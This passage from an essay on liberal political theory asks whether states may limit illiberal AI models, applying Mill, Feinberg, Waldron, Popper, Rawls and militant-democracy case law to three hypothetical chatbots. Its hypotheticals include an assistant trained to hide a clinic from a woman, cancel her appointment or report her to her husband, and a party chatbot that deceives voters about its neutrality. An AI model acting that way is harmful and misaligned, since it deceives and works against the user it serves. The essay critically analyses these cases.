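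A stronger reply is that people within a culture disagree. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* notes that indigenous movements and protesters in the Arab Spring claimed human rights for themselves. Calling women's equality Western treats the elders as the voice of the culture and ignores the women who disagree with them, as does training a model on the elders' sermons.

Dissent does not show that the dissenters are right, and many women in conservative communities support the rules. The Muslim legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other women's religions from outside and overlooked women who argue for equality from within those religions. This is a reason to let such women help write any floor. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the people a system affects need ways to contest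 whose interests it serves. Kazeev and Phan similarly propose publishing numbered versions of the floor, with reasons, so that communities and researchers can challenge them.

### The three cases above and below the floor

In Case A, Rawls's short list allows the elders to build their assistant. The objective floor also allows it if the assistant is truthful about the law and takes the woman's own goals seriously. Giving husbands a veto would put the assistant below a floor that included the whole women's convention. Even then, the treaty would bind the government and not the elders, and the government could meet its duty through schools and legal advice without banning the assistant.

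The model in Case B falls below the objective floor because it is false that members of a minority are stupid and dishonest by nature. Jokes that assert nothing are harder to rule out on this ground. Article 20 of the Covenant probably does not apply to the model's release unless someone intends to stir up hatred and the risk is imminent, as it might be if bots ran the model during a riot. The UN convention on racial discrimination (1965) goes further by requiring states to punish spreading ideas of racial superiority, though the United States refused that duty too.

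In Case C, the party may offer a chatbot that argues for it, just as a model may draft a sales pitch. Presenting campaign material as neutral information violates the floor, but Kazeev and Phan's test for honesty might not detect this. The test compares a model's answers with its own internal probabilities, and retraining can change both, so a thoroughly retrained model could pass while misleading voters. An accuracy test would catch the false claim of neutrality whatever the model's probabilities are. Human-rights law also gives states a reason to make the party disclose whose chatbot it is, because the Human Rights Committee has interpreted the Covenant's right to vote to mean that voters should form their opinions free of manipulative interference.

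## The view that only harm justifies a limit

A floor sets a standard that every community model has to meet. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked instead what could justify interfering with someone. His answer in *On Liberty* (1859), known as the harm principle, was that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. If a man's way of life is bad for him, or repulsive to his neighbours, they may argue with him, plead with him or avoid him, but may not compel him. Mill meant this to restrain the pressure of public opinion as well as the law. He excluded children, who need others to protect them.

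### The corn dealers

Mill came close to exempting speech from state control, even though speech affects other people and can do damage. He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that the authorities can't rule this out without assuming that they are infallible. Even if the opinion is false, people understand the truth better when they see it challenged. On this argument, nobody may suppress a model that tells wives to obey their husbands merely because that advice is wrong.

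Mill thought an opinion can lose its protection because of the circumstances in which someone expresses it. His example is the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. A newspaper should be free to print it, but a man who shouts it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or hands it round there on a placard, may deserve punishment. Because the difference lies in the audience and what it is about to do, a community can't apply Mill's test to a chatbot by giving it a list of forbidden sentences.

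Mill also held that if people are free to do something, others are free to advise them to do it. He could not decide whether this covers someone who makes a living from the advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He thought adults may join together for any purpose that doesn't harm others, provided that nobody has forced or deceived them. The condition about deception matters a good deal for AI assistants.

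### Harm and offence

Mill never defined harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who published four volumes on the limits of criminal law between 1984 and 1990, defined it as a wrongful act or omission that sets back someone's interests, meaning the things in which they have a stake, such as their health. Harm requires both the wrong and the setback. A shopkeeper who goes out of business because a rival sells something better suffers a serious setback but is not wronged. Volunteers who fight as gladiators before a willing audience get hurt, but they are not wronged because they agreed to it.

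One problem with Feinberg's definition is that whether the elders in Case A harm a woman by teaching her to obey now depends partly on whether the teaching wrongs her, which is what people were already arguing about. Some critics say that the definition relies mainly on the word "wrongful" and that harm adds little. The definition also leaves open what a person's interests are. A woman who wants to obey has lost nothing if her interests consist in getting what she wants, but she may have lost a great deal if dignity is good for people whether or not they want it.

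In *Offense to others*, Feinberg (1985) adds a separate principle, that preventing serious offence to others is also a good reason for a law. By offence he means states such as shock, disgust and revulsion, and he distinguishes minor from profound offences. Offence is a lesser evil than harm, so it gives a weaker reason, and Mill's stated principle does not count it as a reason. H.L.A. Hart and Joseph Raz also defend the harm principle, but they would sometimes let the state protect an adult from herself, which Mill and Feinberg refused to do. People who all claim to follow the harm principle can therefore disagree about the same model.

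### Is contempt a harm?

Suppose people use the forum's model in Case B and nobody attacks a member of the minority as a result. In *Dignity and Defamation*, a set of lectures from 2009, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that speech like this can still damage the people it describes.

In a decent society, members of every group count on fair treatment when they leave home. This assurance mostly goes unspoken. Shops don't need signs saying that Muslims are welcome, so people can forget about it and get on with their lives. The state can't supply it alone, since it can't give everyone who enters a school the kind of armed escort it provided in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957. It depends on how millions of ordinary people behave. A few leaflets or one burning cross can damage it disproportionately, because the targets learn that some of their neighbours would treat them as inferiors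 if they could, and other bigots learn that they aren't alone.

Waldron wants laws against hate speech to protect dignity, which he defines in a later book as a person's status as a member of society "in good standing" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Harm in Hate Speech*). He does not claim that these laws reduce violence or change anyone's mind, and his argument does not rest on hurt feelings. In Feinberg's terms, he adds dignity to the interests that other people can wrongfully set back.

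In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thinks this confuses what governments owe citizens with what citizens owe one another. A government must treat every citizen's life as equally important, but a private person may despise others and say so. The popular view that atheists can't be trusted deeply offended Dworkin, because it denied that he was a moral agent. He wrote that no law could rest on that view, but that he had no right to stop others from holding or expressing it.

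Dworkin also argued that a majority loses some of its right to enforce a law if it silenced the law's opponents first. In *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, Weinstein (2017) goes further and argues that a ban on hate speech could sometimes destroy the legitimacy of anti-discrimination laws as applied to the people the ban silenced. Waldron thinks the loss of legitimacy is tiny if the ban has enough safeguards and covers only questions that a society has settled, such as racial equality. Dworkin replied that these questions seemed much less settled in Britain, Germany and the United States than they had decades earlier.

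He also doubted that such a law could be both narrow and useful. A ban on comparing people to vermin would miss most propaganda, because parties that want support instead say that immigrants of another race will destroy the native culture or that they should all go home. A ban wide enough to cover those claims would also cover much ordinary political argument.

In *Autonomy and Free Speech* (2011), the American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker concedes that speech often does more harm than some crimes. He would still protect it because it works through the listener's mind, and the listener can reject it, whereas violence and coercion override the victim's own decisions. In one example, Alice convinces Betty that Betty is worthless, or that Betty should act only to serve Alice's desires. Baker thinks the law must leave Alice alone unless she lies to Betty or manipulates her, which would undermine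 Betty's power to decide. He adds that even a democracy may not give a husband general authority over his wife's body or speech.

Waldron objects that people express their values through actions as well as words, and the law restricts actions when they do enough damage, so the wish to express oneself can't settle whether the law may restrict speech. Steven Shiffrin, in *Freedom of speech and two types of autonomy*, doubts that any single value can support a whole theory of free speech, because social life is too complex.

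Baker's point is more convincing for listeners than for the people being spoken about. A forum member who reads that a minority is dishonest can reject the claim, but members of the minority can't reject it for him, and they are harmed if he then refuses to hire them. Baker accepts such results, since he would also protect Alice's speech if it turned Betty's spouse against Betty. In his favour, many countries already forbid refusing to hire people because of their race, and can punish the refusal without restricting the speech.

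### Seven things a community model can do

Mill, Feinberg and Waldron were not writing about chatbots, so the verdicts below are inferences from their principles. The verdicts assume the user is an adult member of the community. "Limit" means the state has a reason to step in, though other reasons may outweigh it.

| What the model does | Who is affected | Did they consent? | Mill | Feinberg | Waldron |
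|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a norm | The member who asks | Yes | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Voices the norm as true | The member, and anyone the norm ranks lower | She did, if she chose the assistant; others did not | No limit | No limit, barring serious offence to others | No limit in private; perhaps one if it publicly denies a group equal standing |
| Urges her to follow it | The member and her dependants | She did, if she can refuse; a child cannot | No limit if only she bears the risk | No limit if only she bears the risk | No limit in private |
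| Withholds information she needs | The member | No, because she doesn't know | Limit if it deceives her | Limit if someone owed her the answer and her interests suffer | No clear verdict, because nothing is on public view |
| Acts against her as an agent | The member | No | Limit | Limit | Limit, under ordinary law |
| Demeans outsiders | The outsiders | No | No limit, unless it amounts to incitement | Weak reason for a limit, from offence | Limit if public and lasting |
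| Urges violence | The intended victims | No | Limit if the user seems ready to act | Limit if it creates a risk of injury | Limit |

A community member who hears a norm, or an appeal to follow it, can still decide for herself, but if the assistant hides something from her, she can't, and the consent Mill relied on is missing. Mill thought the state could require warning labels on poison, because no buyer could want to be unaware that a product is poisonous. By the same reasoning, a state could require an assistant to make clear to members the difference between its religious teaching and their legal rights.

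Silence is harder to judge than lying. Mill thought people should normally answer for the harm they do, but only in clear cases for harm they fail to prevent. An assistant that invites women to ask it anything, but whose makers trained it to hide a helpline from women who ask for one, is probably a clear case, unlike a sermon that leaves out the helpline's number.

An agent is a model that can act as well as write, for example by sending messages or changing bookings through software it has been given access to. Defences of free speech don't help to justify an action like cancelling a woman's appointment, because she has no message to reject. In *Hate-Speech Bans are at Odds with Central Principles of Liberalism*, Kramer allows laws against communication only where the conduct is also a serious wrong apart from what it communicates. A law against this cancellation would seem to pass even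 that strict test.

The elders might reply that she agreed to all this when she signed up. Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. He also held that almost no promise, except those about money, should be wholly irrevocable. On that view she could withdraw her agreement at any time, and the assistant would then have to stop.

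### May she see a doctor?

Suppose a woman asks the elders' assistant whether she may see a doctor without her husband's consent, and the law where she lives allows her to.

The assistant can answer that the elders teach wives to ask their husbands first, which is an accurate report of a norm. Mill likewise wanted public examinations on disputed subjects such as religion to test only knowledge of who holds which opinion and on what grounds.

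The answer "No, you need his consent" is a harder case, because "may" can refer to religious duty or to law. Mill would protect the answer as a statement of religious duty, which presents the norm as true. But a worried woman could easily take it as a claim about the law, and that claim is false. The assistant can prevent this misunderstanding by adding that the law leaves the decision to her.

If the assistant urges her to wait until her husband comes home, whether that advice is permissible depends on the risk and on who bears it. Mill would let a passer-by grab a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the harm is not certain, Mill thought one should warn the man and let him choose. So the assistant may advise her to wait if she has a rash, but if she has chest pain it should tell her what she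 is risking. If her baby has the fever, the advice endangers someone who can't consent, and Mill denied that parents may do as they like with their children.

Perhaps she says that her husband will never agree and asks who else could help. If the elders have trained the assistant to deny that a local clinic sees women alone, it deprives her of information she needs to choose at all. If she goes untreated and gets worse, her case meets Feinberg's definition of harm, because a wrongful act has set back her interest in her health.

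An assistant with access to her calendar could go further and cancel the visit or message her husband. Telling him is also communication, but it uses her private question against her. A clear notice that husbands can read every conversation would remove the deception, and she might then ask someone else.

The last two rows of the table apply only if the conversation goes further. The assistant might demean outsiders by calling women of other faiths immoral for seeing doctors alone. Or the husband might ask how to stop his wife, and the assistant might tell him to lock her in. If he is angry and she is in the next room, this is much like the case of the mob outside the corn dealer's house.

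### When the speaker is a machine

A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, but for Mill a large audience is not itself a reason for a limit. He would let a newspaper print an opinion that a man could be punished for shouting to an angry mob, though the newspaper reaches more people. Still, among a million users a few will be close to hurting someone, and a model that encourages everybody will encourage them. A newspaper can't tell which of its readers are dangerous, whereas people often tell a chatbot what they are planning. When analysts posed as users to test Gab's chatbot Arya, one of these users said they wanted to act. A deployer can apply Mill's test better than a newspaper can, by making the model respond differently to someone who says they plan to hurt somebody.

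Waldron's argument doesn't cover most of these conversations, because they are private. He is concerned with expressions of hatred that are public, visible and more or less permanent, and a chat that a woman never sees can't make her feel less secure in the street. His argument could apply to Arya's tens of thousands of replies on X, which are public. Mill's case for tolerating false opinions is also weaker for private chats, because it assumes that other people will answer those opinions, and nobody else is there to do so.

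Baker assumes that listeners can weigh what they hear. That is harder for them if they think the chatbot is a neutral reference work, or if the elders have told them that its answers carry the elders' authority. People trust preachers and doctors in the same way, so this trust alone doesn't set machines apart, and how much people believe such models is an empirical question. If a model's makers exploit that trust by concealing whose views it expresses, they are deceiving its users, and the protection Baker defends does not cover manipulative lies.

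It is also unclear who the author of an assistant's output is. Baker and Dworkin protect people who express their own convictions, so their arguments require a person behind the words. The elders express their convictions when the assistant repeats what they teach, but they may not be doing so when it produces a ruling that none of them wrote or would accept. Members of a forum that can't release its model can still post their opinions, so a limit on the model restricts them less than a limit on their posts would. Mill's argument is easier to apply to AI models, because he also cared about the people who lose the chance to hear an opinion, and to them it may not matter who the author is.

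Feinberg's definition of harm requires a wrongdoer. Usually there is one, such as the elders who trained the assistant to hide the clinic, or a deployer who gave it access to bookings without checking what it would do. But a woman may suffer a serious setback because of an answer that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and in that case nobody has harmed her in Feinberg's sense.

### Gradual and cumulative harm

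A cancelled appointment harms an identifiable person at a particular time, but many people who worry about illiberal models have a slower kind of harm in mind. Ten years of an assistant's answers about obedience, together with sermons and her parents' advice, may leave a woman unable to imagine having a career, even if no single answer would. Neither Mill nor Feinberg offers a way to determine which answer harmed her, or how much of the harm the assistant caused.

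Feinberg called the version of this problem that involves many people "accumulative harm." In *Rights against Polluters*, Kernohan explains the idea with car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but many cars together can make the air unhealthy. Kernohan concludes that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests, because the main theories of rights can't justify protection against this kind of harm.

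Regulators can do that for exhaust, because they can measure the air and set a limit for each car. There is no agreed way to measure the cumulative effect of many models demeaning the same minority, let alone an agreed safe level. Baker would reject the comparison, because people can reject an argument but can't choose whether smoke harms them. Waldron comes closest to an answer, because the assurance he describes, like clean air, depends on what everyone does. But his argument that a few public displays can do disproportionate damage doesn't carry over to thousands of private answers.

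Raz defined harm differently, as reducing a person's ability to choose among worthwhile options. That would cover a woman whose prospects shrink over ten years. It would also cover many strict religious upbringings that involve no AI, so a state that acted on this definition would have to interfere with much of what Mill wanted to protect. Mill's remedy was to make sure that every child got an education. This helps girls before they use the assistant, but it doesn't justify limiting the assistant.

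### What the harm principle allows in the three cases

On this view, the elders in Case A may build and share their assistant, and it may tell the woman to turn down the job. Mill reasoned similarly about a harder case, Mormon polygamy. He thought it violated liberty by chaining half of the community, yet he opposed suppressing it by force as long as the wives accepted it and anyone dissatisfied could leave. So it also matters in Case A whether women in the congregation can leave. The state may still forbid the assistant to mislead the woman about the law or to contact her employer behind her back. Hart and Raz might allow the state to do more for her sake.

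The three writers disagree about Case B. Mill would let the forum build and release its model, and would step in only if someone used it to incite violence. Feinberg could appeal to offence, but that is a weak reason when people can choose not to download the file. Waldron would care most about whether the output appears in public. A copy that someone runs at home barely affects the minority's assurance, while accounts that post its claims publicly directly undermine it. If the law sets a limit based on harm, it seems better to restrict public posting than the file, because the damage is easier to identify and the state doesn't have to track down every copy.

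In Case C, the party is free to use a chatbot to win votes, even though its rivals lose as a result. Mill compared such losses to those of competitors for a job, and thought society should step in only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Presenting campaign material as neutral information is at least close to fraud. The effect on any one voter is probably small, which raises the problem of cumulative harm again, but the state can identify the deception as a wrong without measuring its effects. Waldron's argument doesn't apply, since the chatbot denies nobody's equal standing. Mill's treatment of poison suggests the remedy, which is to let the party keep its chatbot but require a label saying that the party runs it.

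## The view that tolerance may defend itself

The harm principle deals with acts that hurt particular people, but some groups do little damage while weak and would take away other people's freedoms if they came to power. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the freedoms of those who would use them to abolish it. Its defenders would judge an illiberal model mainly by whether it helps such a group succeed.

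### Popper's paradox

In a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper described what he called the paradox of tolerance. He argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, even people who set out to destroy tolerance, and does not defend itself against them, tolerance will disappear.

People who cite the note often stop there. Popper went on to say that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be very unwise as long as people can answer them with argument and public opinion keeps them in check. He still thought society should claim the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue at all. They may forbid their followers to listen to rational argument and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols".

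Popper ends the note with a broader claim, that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, argues that Popper meant to allow suppression only where a movement teaches or threatens violence. Mounk blames a popular cartoon, which mixes real quotations with misleading paraphrases, for turning the note into a general case for censorship. Mounk's reading fits the middle of the note better than the end, where Popper does not mention violence. Popper clearly wanted to try argument before force, but it is less clear exactly when he would have used force.

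Suppose the elders in Case A train their assistant to tell members that every outside argument is a trick. That would match only half of Popper's description of people who refuse to argue, unless the assistant also taught members to use violence.

### Rawls on intolerant sects

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues that a religious sect that would deny other people equal freedom could not complain if they refused to tolerate it. He reasons that a complaint appeals to a principle both sides accept, and the sect rejects equal liberty.

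It doesn't follow that others may suppress the sect. Citizens have a duty to uphold a just constitution, even when others are willing to act unjustly. They may restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Until then, the state can make the sect's members respect other people's rights while leaving them free to preach.

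Rawls was patient with weak intolerant sects because he thought that people who benefit from a just constitution tend to become loyal to it, so such a sect would gradually grow more tolerant. He recognized that a sect might be strong enough at the start to impose its will, or might grow too quickly for this process to work. In those cases, he wrote, philosophy alone cannot determine what to do.

Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), doubts that intolerance fades in this way, because a group stuck on the fringe may feel alienated and become more radical. Medina also thinks Rawls's later rule, which allows limits on political speech only in a constitutional crisis, could take effect too late. Extremists of the left and right used their political freedoms to help bring down Germany's Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic.

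The fall of the Weimar Republic is weaker evidence for suppressing intolerant movements than it looks. Mounk points out that the republic's constitution allowed wide-ranging censorship in practice, and several German states banned Hitler from speaking in public during the 1920s. These bans did not save the republic, but the authorities were lenient with the Nazis in other ways, so stricter enforcement might have worked better.

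### From Loewenstein to the German constitution

The phrase "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), he argued that fascism was more a technique for taking power than a set of ideas. Fascists used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament against the system that provided them, so he did not expect argument to defeat them. He surveyed the laws that European democracies had passed against private militias, party uniforms and subversive parties, and urged other democracies to do the same, even if that meant violating fundamental principles. Popper and Rawls were much more cautious.

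West Germany wrote a version of the doctrine into its constitution in 1949. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide this, and a ban needs the votes of two-thirds of the panel's judges. The court has banned two parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won only 2.2% of the vote at the previous election, but the court held that a party's chances of success did not matter.

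Germany's Federal Constitutional Court changed its mind in 2017, in a case against the neo-Nazi National Democratic Party (NPD). The judges found that the NPD wanted, and was systematically working towards, an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and that this aim violated human dignity. They still refused to ban the party. A ban now requires weighty, concrete signs that success is at least possible, though it need not be likely. The NPD had won 1.3% of the vote at the 2013 federal election and held no seats in any state parliament. The court added that a party could also become dangerous by creating a climate of fear, but did not find that the NPD had done so to the necessary degree.

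Parliament then amended the constitution so that the court could cut off a party's public funding without finding that the party might succeed. In 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years.

### What the courts ask

The European Court of Human Rights developed a similar approach in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, an Islamist party, was the largest in Turkey's parliament and had led a coalition government before the Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved it in 1998. The European judges upheld the dissolution unanimously. They found that Refah wanted separate legal systems for different religious communities, with Islamic law for Muslims, and that its leaders had not ruled out force. Refah also had a real chance of governing alone. The judges said that a state does not have to wait until such a party has taken power and begun to carry out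 its plans.

These rulings depend on a group's aims, its methods, its capacity to succeed and how soon the danger might arrive. By contrast, the American test for speech, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), gives almost no weight to aims.

| | German court, 2017 | European court, 2003 | US Supreme Court, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Abolishing human dignity, democracy or the rule of law | A society incompatible with democracy | Only the intent to cause lawless action |
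| Means | Systematic work towards those aims, even if lawful | Unlawful means, or lawful ones that serve such aims | Incitement |
| Capacity | Weighty signs that success is possible | A real chance of taking power | The speech is likely to cause lawless action |
| Imminence | Not required | Near enough to justify acting before the party takes power | Required |

The courts differed partly because the first two were ruling on political parties and the third on a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally. Dissolving a party takes months or years in court, so a rule that allowed a ban only when violence was minutes away would be useless.

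### The dispute over the AfD

Germans are now arguing about how these tests apply to Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that came second in the 2025 federal election with about a fifth of the vote. In November 2023, AfD politicians, wealthy businesspeople and right-wing extremists met in Potsdam and discussed pressing people from migrant families, including German citizens, to leave the country. Correctiv, the newsroom that revealed the meeting, explains in its record of the dispute, *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, that the federal government or either chamber of parliament may apply for a ban.

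In June 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, concluded in a report of about 1,500 pages that the AfD is unconstitutional, according to *Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026). In August, ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported that at least 1,051 jurists had signed an open letter demanding that ban proceedings start at once.

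Politicians are divided over banning the AfD, sometimes within the same party. Correctiv reports that Cem Özdemir, a Green state premier, and the Social Democratic defence minister, Boris Pistorius, proposed proceedings against only the AfD's ethnic-nationalist wing, concentrating on four eastern states. In September, after the AfD did well in Saxony-Anhalt's election, the Christian Democratic premier Hendrik Wüst asked for a group of federal and state experts to examine the options. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, from the same party, thinks the legal hurdles are very high, and the Bavarian leader Markus Söder worries about making martyrs of the AfD. In a poll in May, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one. On 27 November, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026) reported that Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, expected a ban application in 2027.

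The AfD clearly has the capacity that the NPD lacked. The legal dispute is mostly about its aims, and about whether the whole party shares the views of its eastern branches. But a ban would deprive about a fifth of voters of the party they chose, and a test that requires a party to be strong allows a ban only once banning the party has become politically difficult.

### Is the threat the model or the movement?

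These tests apply to organisations. A model can't take over a government, so any threat to a democracy would come from the party, sect or forum behind it. The model matters as evidence of what the organisation wants, or as something that makes the organisation stronger.

In the Refah case, the European judges asked whether they could attribute the leaders' speeches and actions to the party as a whole. Instructions that a party wrote for its chatbot would be good evidence of its aims, because somebody at the party chose the words. An answer that the chatbot gave after an hour of leading questions would be poor evidence, since perhaps nobody at the party agrees with it. Training data would often be hard to judge. In Case B, for example, the forum's members wrote the posts, but over many years and without meaning them as a programme.

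A chatbot could also increase a party's capacity by talking to far more voters than its volunteers can reach. A court that requires weighty signs of possible success should ask for evidence of how much support this would win.

The remedies don't fit models well either. When the German court bans a party, it dissolves the organisation, forbids anyone to set up a replacement and can confiscate its property. None of this removes copies of an open-weight model from supporters' computers, and taking down the model would leave the party free to pursue the same aims by other means. Sometimes there is no organisation to ban, as with GPT-4chan, which was made by one researcher who had no plan to abolish the democratic order.

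### The three cases under the four tests

Case C, the party chatbot that passes for a neutral source, needs two rows here because the result depends on what the party wants.

| | Aims | Means | Capacity | Imminence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Not met if the elders accept equal citizenship | Persuasion | Not met | Not met |
| Case B | Possibly met | Mockery, perhaps intimidation | Usually not met | Not met |
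| Case C, democratic party | Not met | Deception | Met if the party is large | No threat to democracy |
| Case C, large antidemocratic party | Met | Deception, among others | Met | Depends on how close it is to power |

The elders in Case A don't ask the law to make wives obey. A sect that wanted religious law to govern its members' marriages would be closer to Refah. But a congregation of a few hundred people has no prospect of changing the constitution, so it doesn't meet the capacity test, whatever its aims. The state can protect the woman if she takes the job, but this doctrine gives it no reason to interfere with the assistant.

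Rawls would expect the congregation to become more tolerant over time. This change depends on its members having some experience of the wider society, and an assistant that answers all their questions from one doctrine might slow it. This could matter if many congregations adopted the same file. Even then, sharing a model wouldn't make them a movement any more than sharing a hymn book would. A court would have to show that they were working together towards a political goal.

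The forum in Case B may hold opinions much like the NPD's, but it has no programme, candidates or members who must follow instructions. It might still meet the capacity test through intimidation, if its users used the model to run a swarm of bots that threatened members of the minority whenever they spoke at council meetings or posted about local politics. The 2017 judgment concerned parties, so it would not apply directly, but its reasoning about a climate of fear would. The state should then stop the threats and the people who organise them.

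Militant democracy gives no reason to stop the chatbot in Case C if the party behind it is democratic, no matter how large the party is or how many voters it misleads. This is a gap in the view, because deceiving voters damages elections whatever the party stands for. The case for a label has to rest on another principle, such as Mill's exception for fraud.

If a party with a fifth of the vote wants to strip some citizens of their citizenship, its chatbot may meet the capacity test as one of the party's tools. But a court convinced of this would have grounds to act against the party itself, and it would be odd to ban the chatbot while letting the party keep running for office. Limiting the chatbot alone makes more sense if the chatbot does something specific, such as telling naturalised citizens they are not allowed to vote.

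### Who decides who the enemy is?

The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017) that a democracy cannot decide democratically who its enemies are, because that decision determines who may take part in deciding. Whoever makes it needs a good deal of discretion, which people in power can use to get rid of their rivals. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman conclude that militant democracy can do the damage it is supposed to prevent.

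Mounk makes a similar point about censorship, which he thinks is almost by definition controlled by the powerful. He also notes how easily people can use Popper's argument against different groups. German writers have used it to call for a ban on the AfD, while British commentators have used it against fundamentalist Islam and immigrants from Pakistan. One government could likewise apply a rule against "intolerant" models to a nationalist party's chatbot, and the next could apply it to a mosque's assistant.

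Some governments already use the label "extremist" against peaceful people. Russian courts have banned as extremist the Jehovah's Witnesses, opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption organisation, and an "international LGBT movement" that does not exist as an organisation. China's rules for generative AI forbid the promotion of extremism, terrorism and discrimination. An official could use such rules to treat R1 1776, a model Perplexity retrained to discuss the Tiananmen killings, as a threat to the constitutional order.

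There is also evidence of political censorship in existing models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 answers to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. The answers came from 14 models made by Western, Chinese and Russian companies. The paper counts a refusal to answer as "hard" censorship, and the omission of something that most of the other models mention, such as an accusation of genocide, as "soft" censorship. About 3.3% of the answers were refusals. Both kinds of censorship appeared in models from every region, and mostly affected figures from the developer's home country.

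These models date from 2024, and the method can't show whether anyone intended an omission or detect anything that nearly all the models leave out. But Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when prompted in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in traditional Chinese. Censorship of a country's texts can apparently affect models that its government has no power over.

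The critics' argument is stronger for models than for parties. A government that bans a party has to do so publicly, and the party can defend itself in court. If officials tell developers which views count as extremist, a model may leave those views out of its answers. The user doesn't know that anything is missing, and the people whose views were left out have no decision to appeal against.

Mounk adds that the danger may be smaller than defenders of bans think. Fifty years ago, most Americans thought that gay sex and interracial marriage were deeply immoral. Most now accept both, even though people were free to preach against them throughout. He sees the same trend in Western Europe, but many countries there restrict hate speech, so the trend there doesn't show that unrestricted debate changed people's minds.

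### How defenders reply

Alexander Kirshner, in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), accepts much of the criticism. He thinks that even opponents of democracy have a legitimate interest in taking part in it, so restricting them does some moral harm even when it is justified. A democracy should therefore not restrict its opponents for their beliefs or to make itself more ideal. It may act when they are stopping others from taking part, but it remains responsible for the damage its own measures do.

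This would have ruled out the ban on the German Communists, after which prosecutors investigated many thousands of people, often for minor political activity. For AI models, it gives a clear answer in some cases, regardless of the ideology or size of the group involved. A chatbot that gives members of a minority the wrong election date interferes with their right to vote, even if the party running it is tiny, while a chatbot that argues that democracy has failed does not interfere with anyone's rights.

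The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller thinks the definition of an enemy need not depend on the government's tastes. He has proposed looking for parties that try to permanently exclude or disempower part of the people, or that systematically attack their dignity. This standard would cover a party that wants to drive out citizens because of their ancestry, but not one that wants less immigration. Defenders also point out that if nobody may exclude a party that plans to exclude others, that party will exclude them if it wins.

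These replies work well against the claim that every definition of an enemy is arbitrary, but less well against the claim that governments will abuse the definition. The safeguard against abuse is an independent court, and a government that wants to abuse the power will try to control the courts first. In Turkey's case, the European court upheld the ban on Refah, but found in several later cases that Turkey had violated the rights of Kurdish parties by dissolving them. The ban on Refah also didn't end its politicians' careers. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former member, has governed Turkey since 2003, and opposition leaders have gone to prison under his rule. Someone who favours bans can say that the judges were right to worry about Refah, and a critic can reply that the ban achieved nothing and that Erdoğan inherited the legal means to ban other parties.

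If a state uses militant democracy against models at all, it could limit the risk by adopting safeguards like Germany's. The government would have to apply to an independent court, publish its evidence and show that a particular organisation could succeed. It could not draw up a list of opinions that no model may express. Less drastic measures would require less proof. Germany stopped funding the NPD without having to prove that the party might win, and a government could similarly refuse to fund an antidemocratic party's chatbot, or to use it in schools, while leaving the party free to run it.

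## The view that partisan models are a kind of press

A party that realigns an open-weight model to argue its case is arguably doing what parties have long done with newspapers, and so deserves the same freedom. German Social Democrats founded *Vorwärts* in 1876, and *L'Humanité* was the French Communist Party's official paper for most of the twentieth century. Readers did not expect either paper to be fair to its opponents.

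This argument relies on the press as a whole. Each paper can be narrow, and need not be good for its own readers, because people can start and read others. Someone who can buy a socialist, a liberal and a conservative paper may learn more than someone with a single balanced paper, whose editor decides what counts as balance. If models are like newspapers, a society could have chatbots from parties, churches and trade unions, with Gab's Arya as one more.

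### Balance within outlets or variety between them

Media scholars call a range of views within one outlet "internal pluralism" and a range of outlets with different views "external pluralism." The United States has used law to promote both.

Under the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required radio and television stations to cover important public issues and do so fairly. In 1964 a preacher attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a Pennsylvania radio station, and the FCC ordered the station to give Cook time to reply. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) because radio frequencies are scarce. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away, so it may ask those who get a licence to share the air with other views. The judges held that the rights of listeners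 came before those of broadcasters. The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy so as not to owe anyone airtime. The judges called this speculative but said they could reconsider if it happened. The FCC later decided that the broadcasters had been right, and it abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

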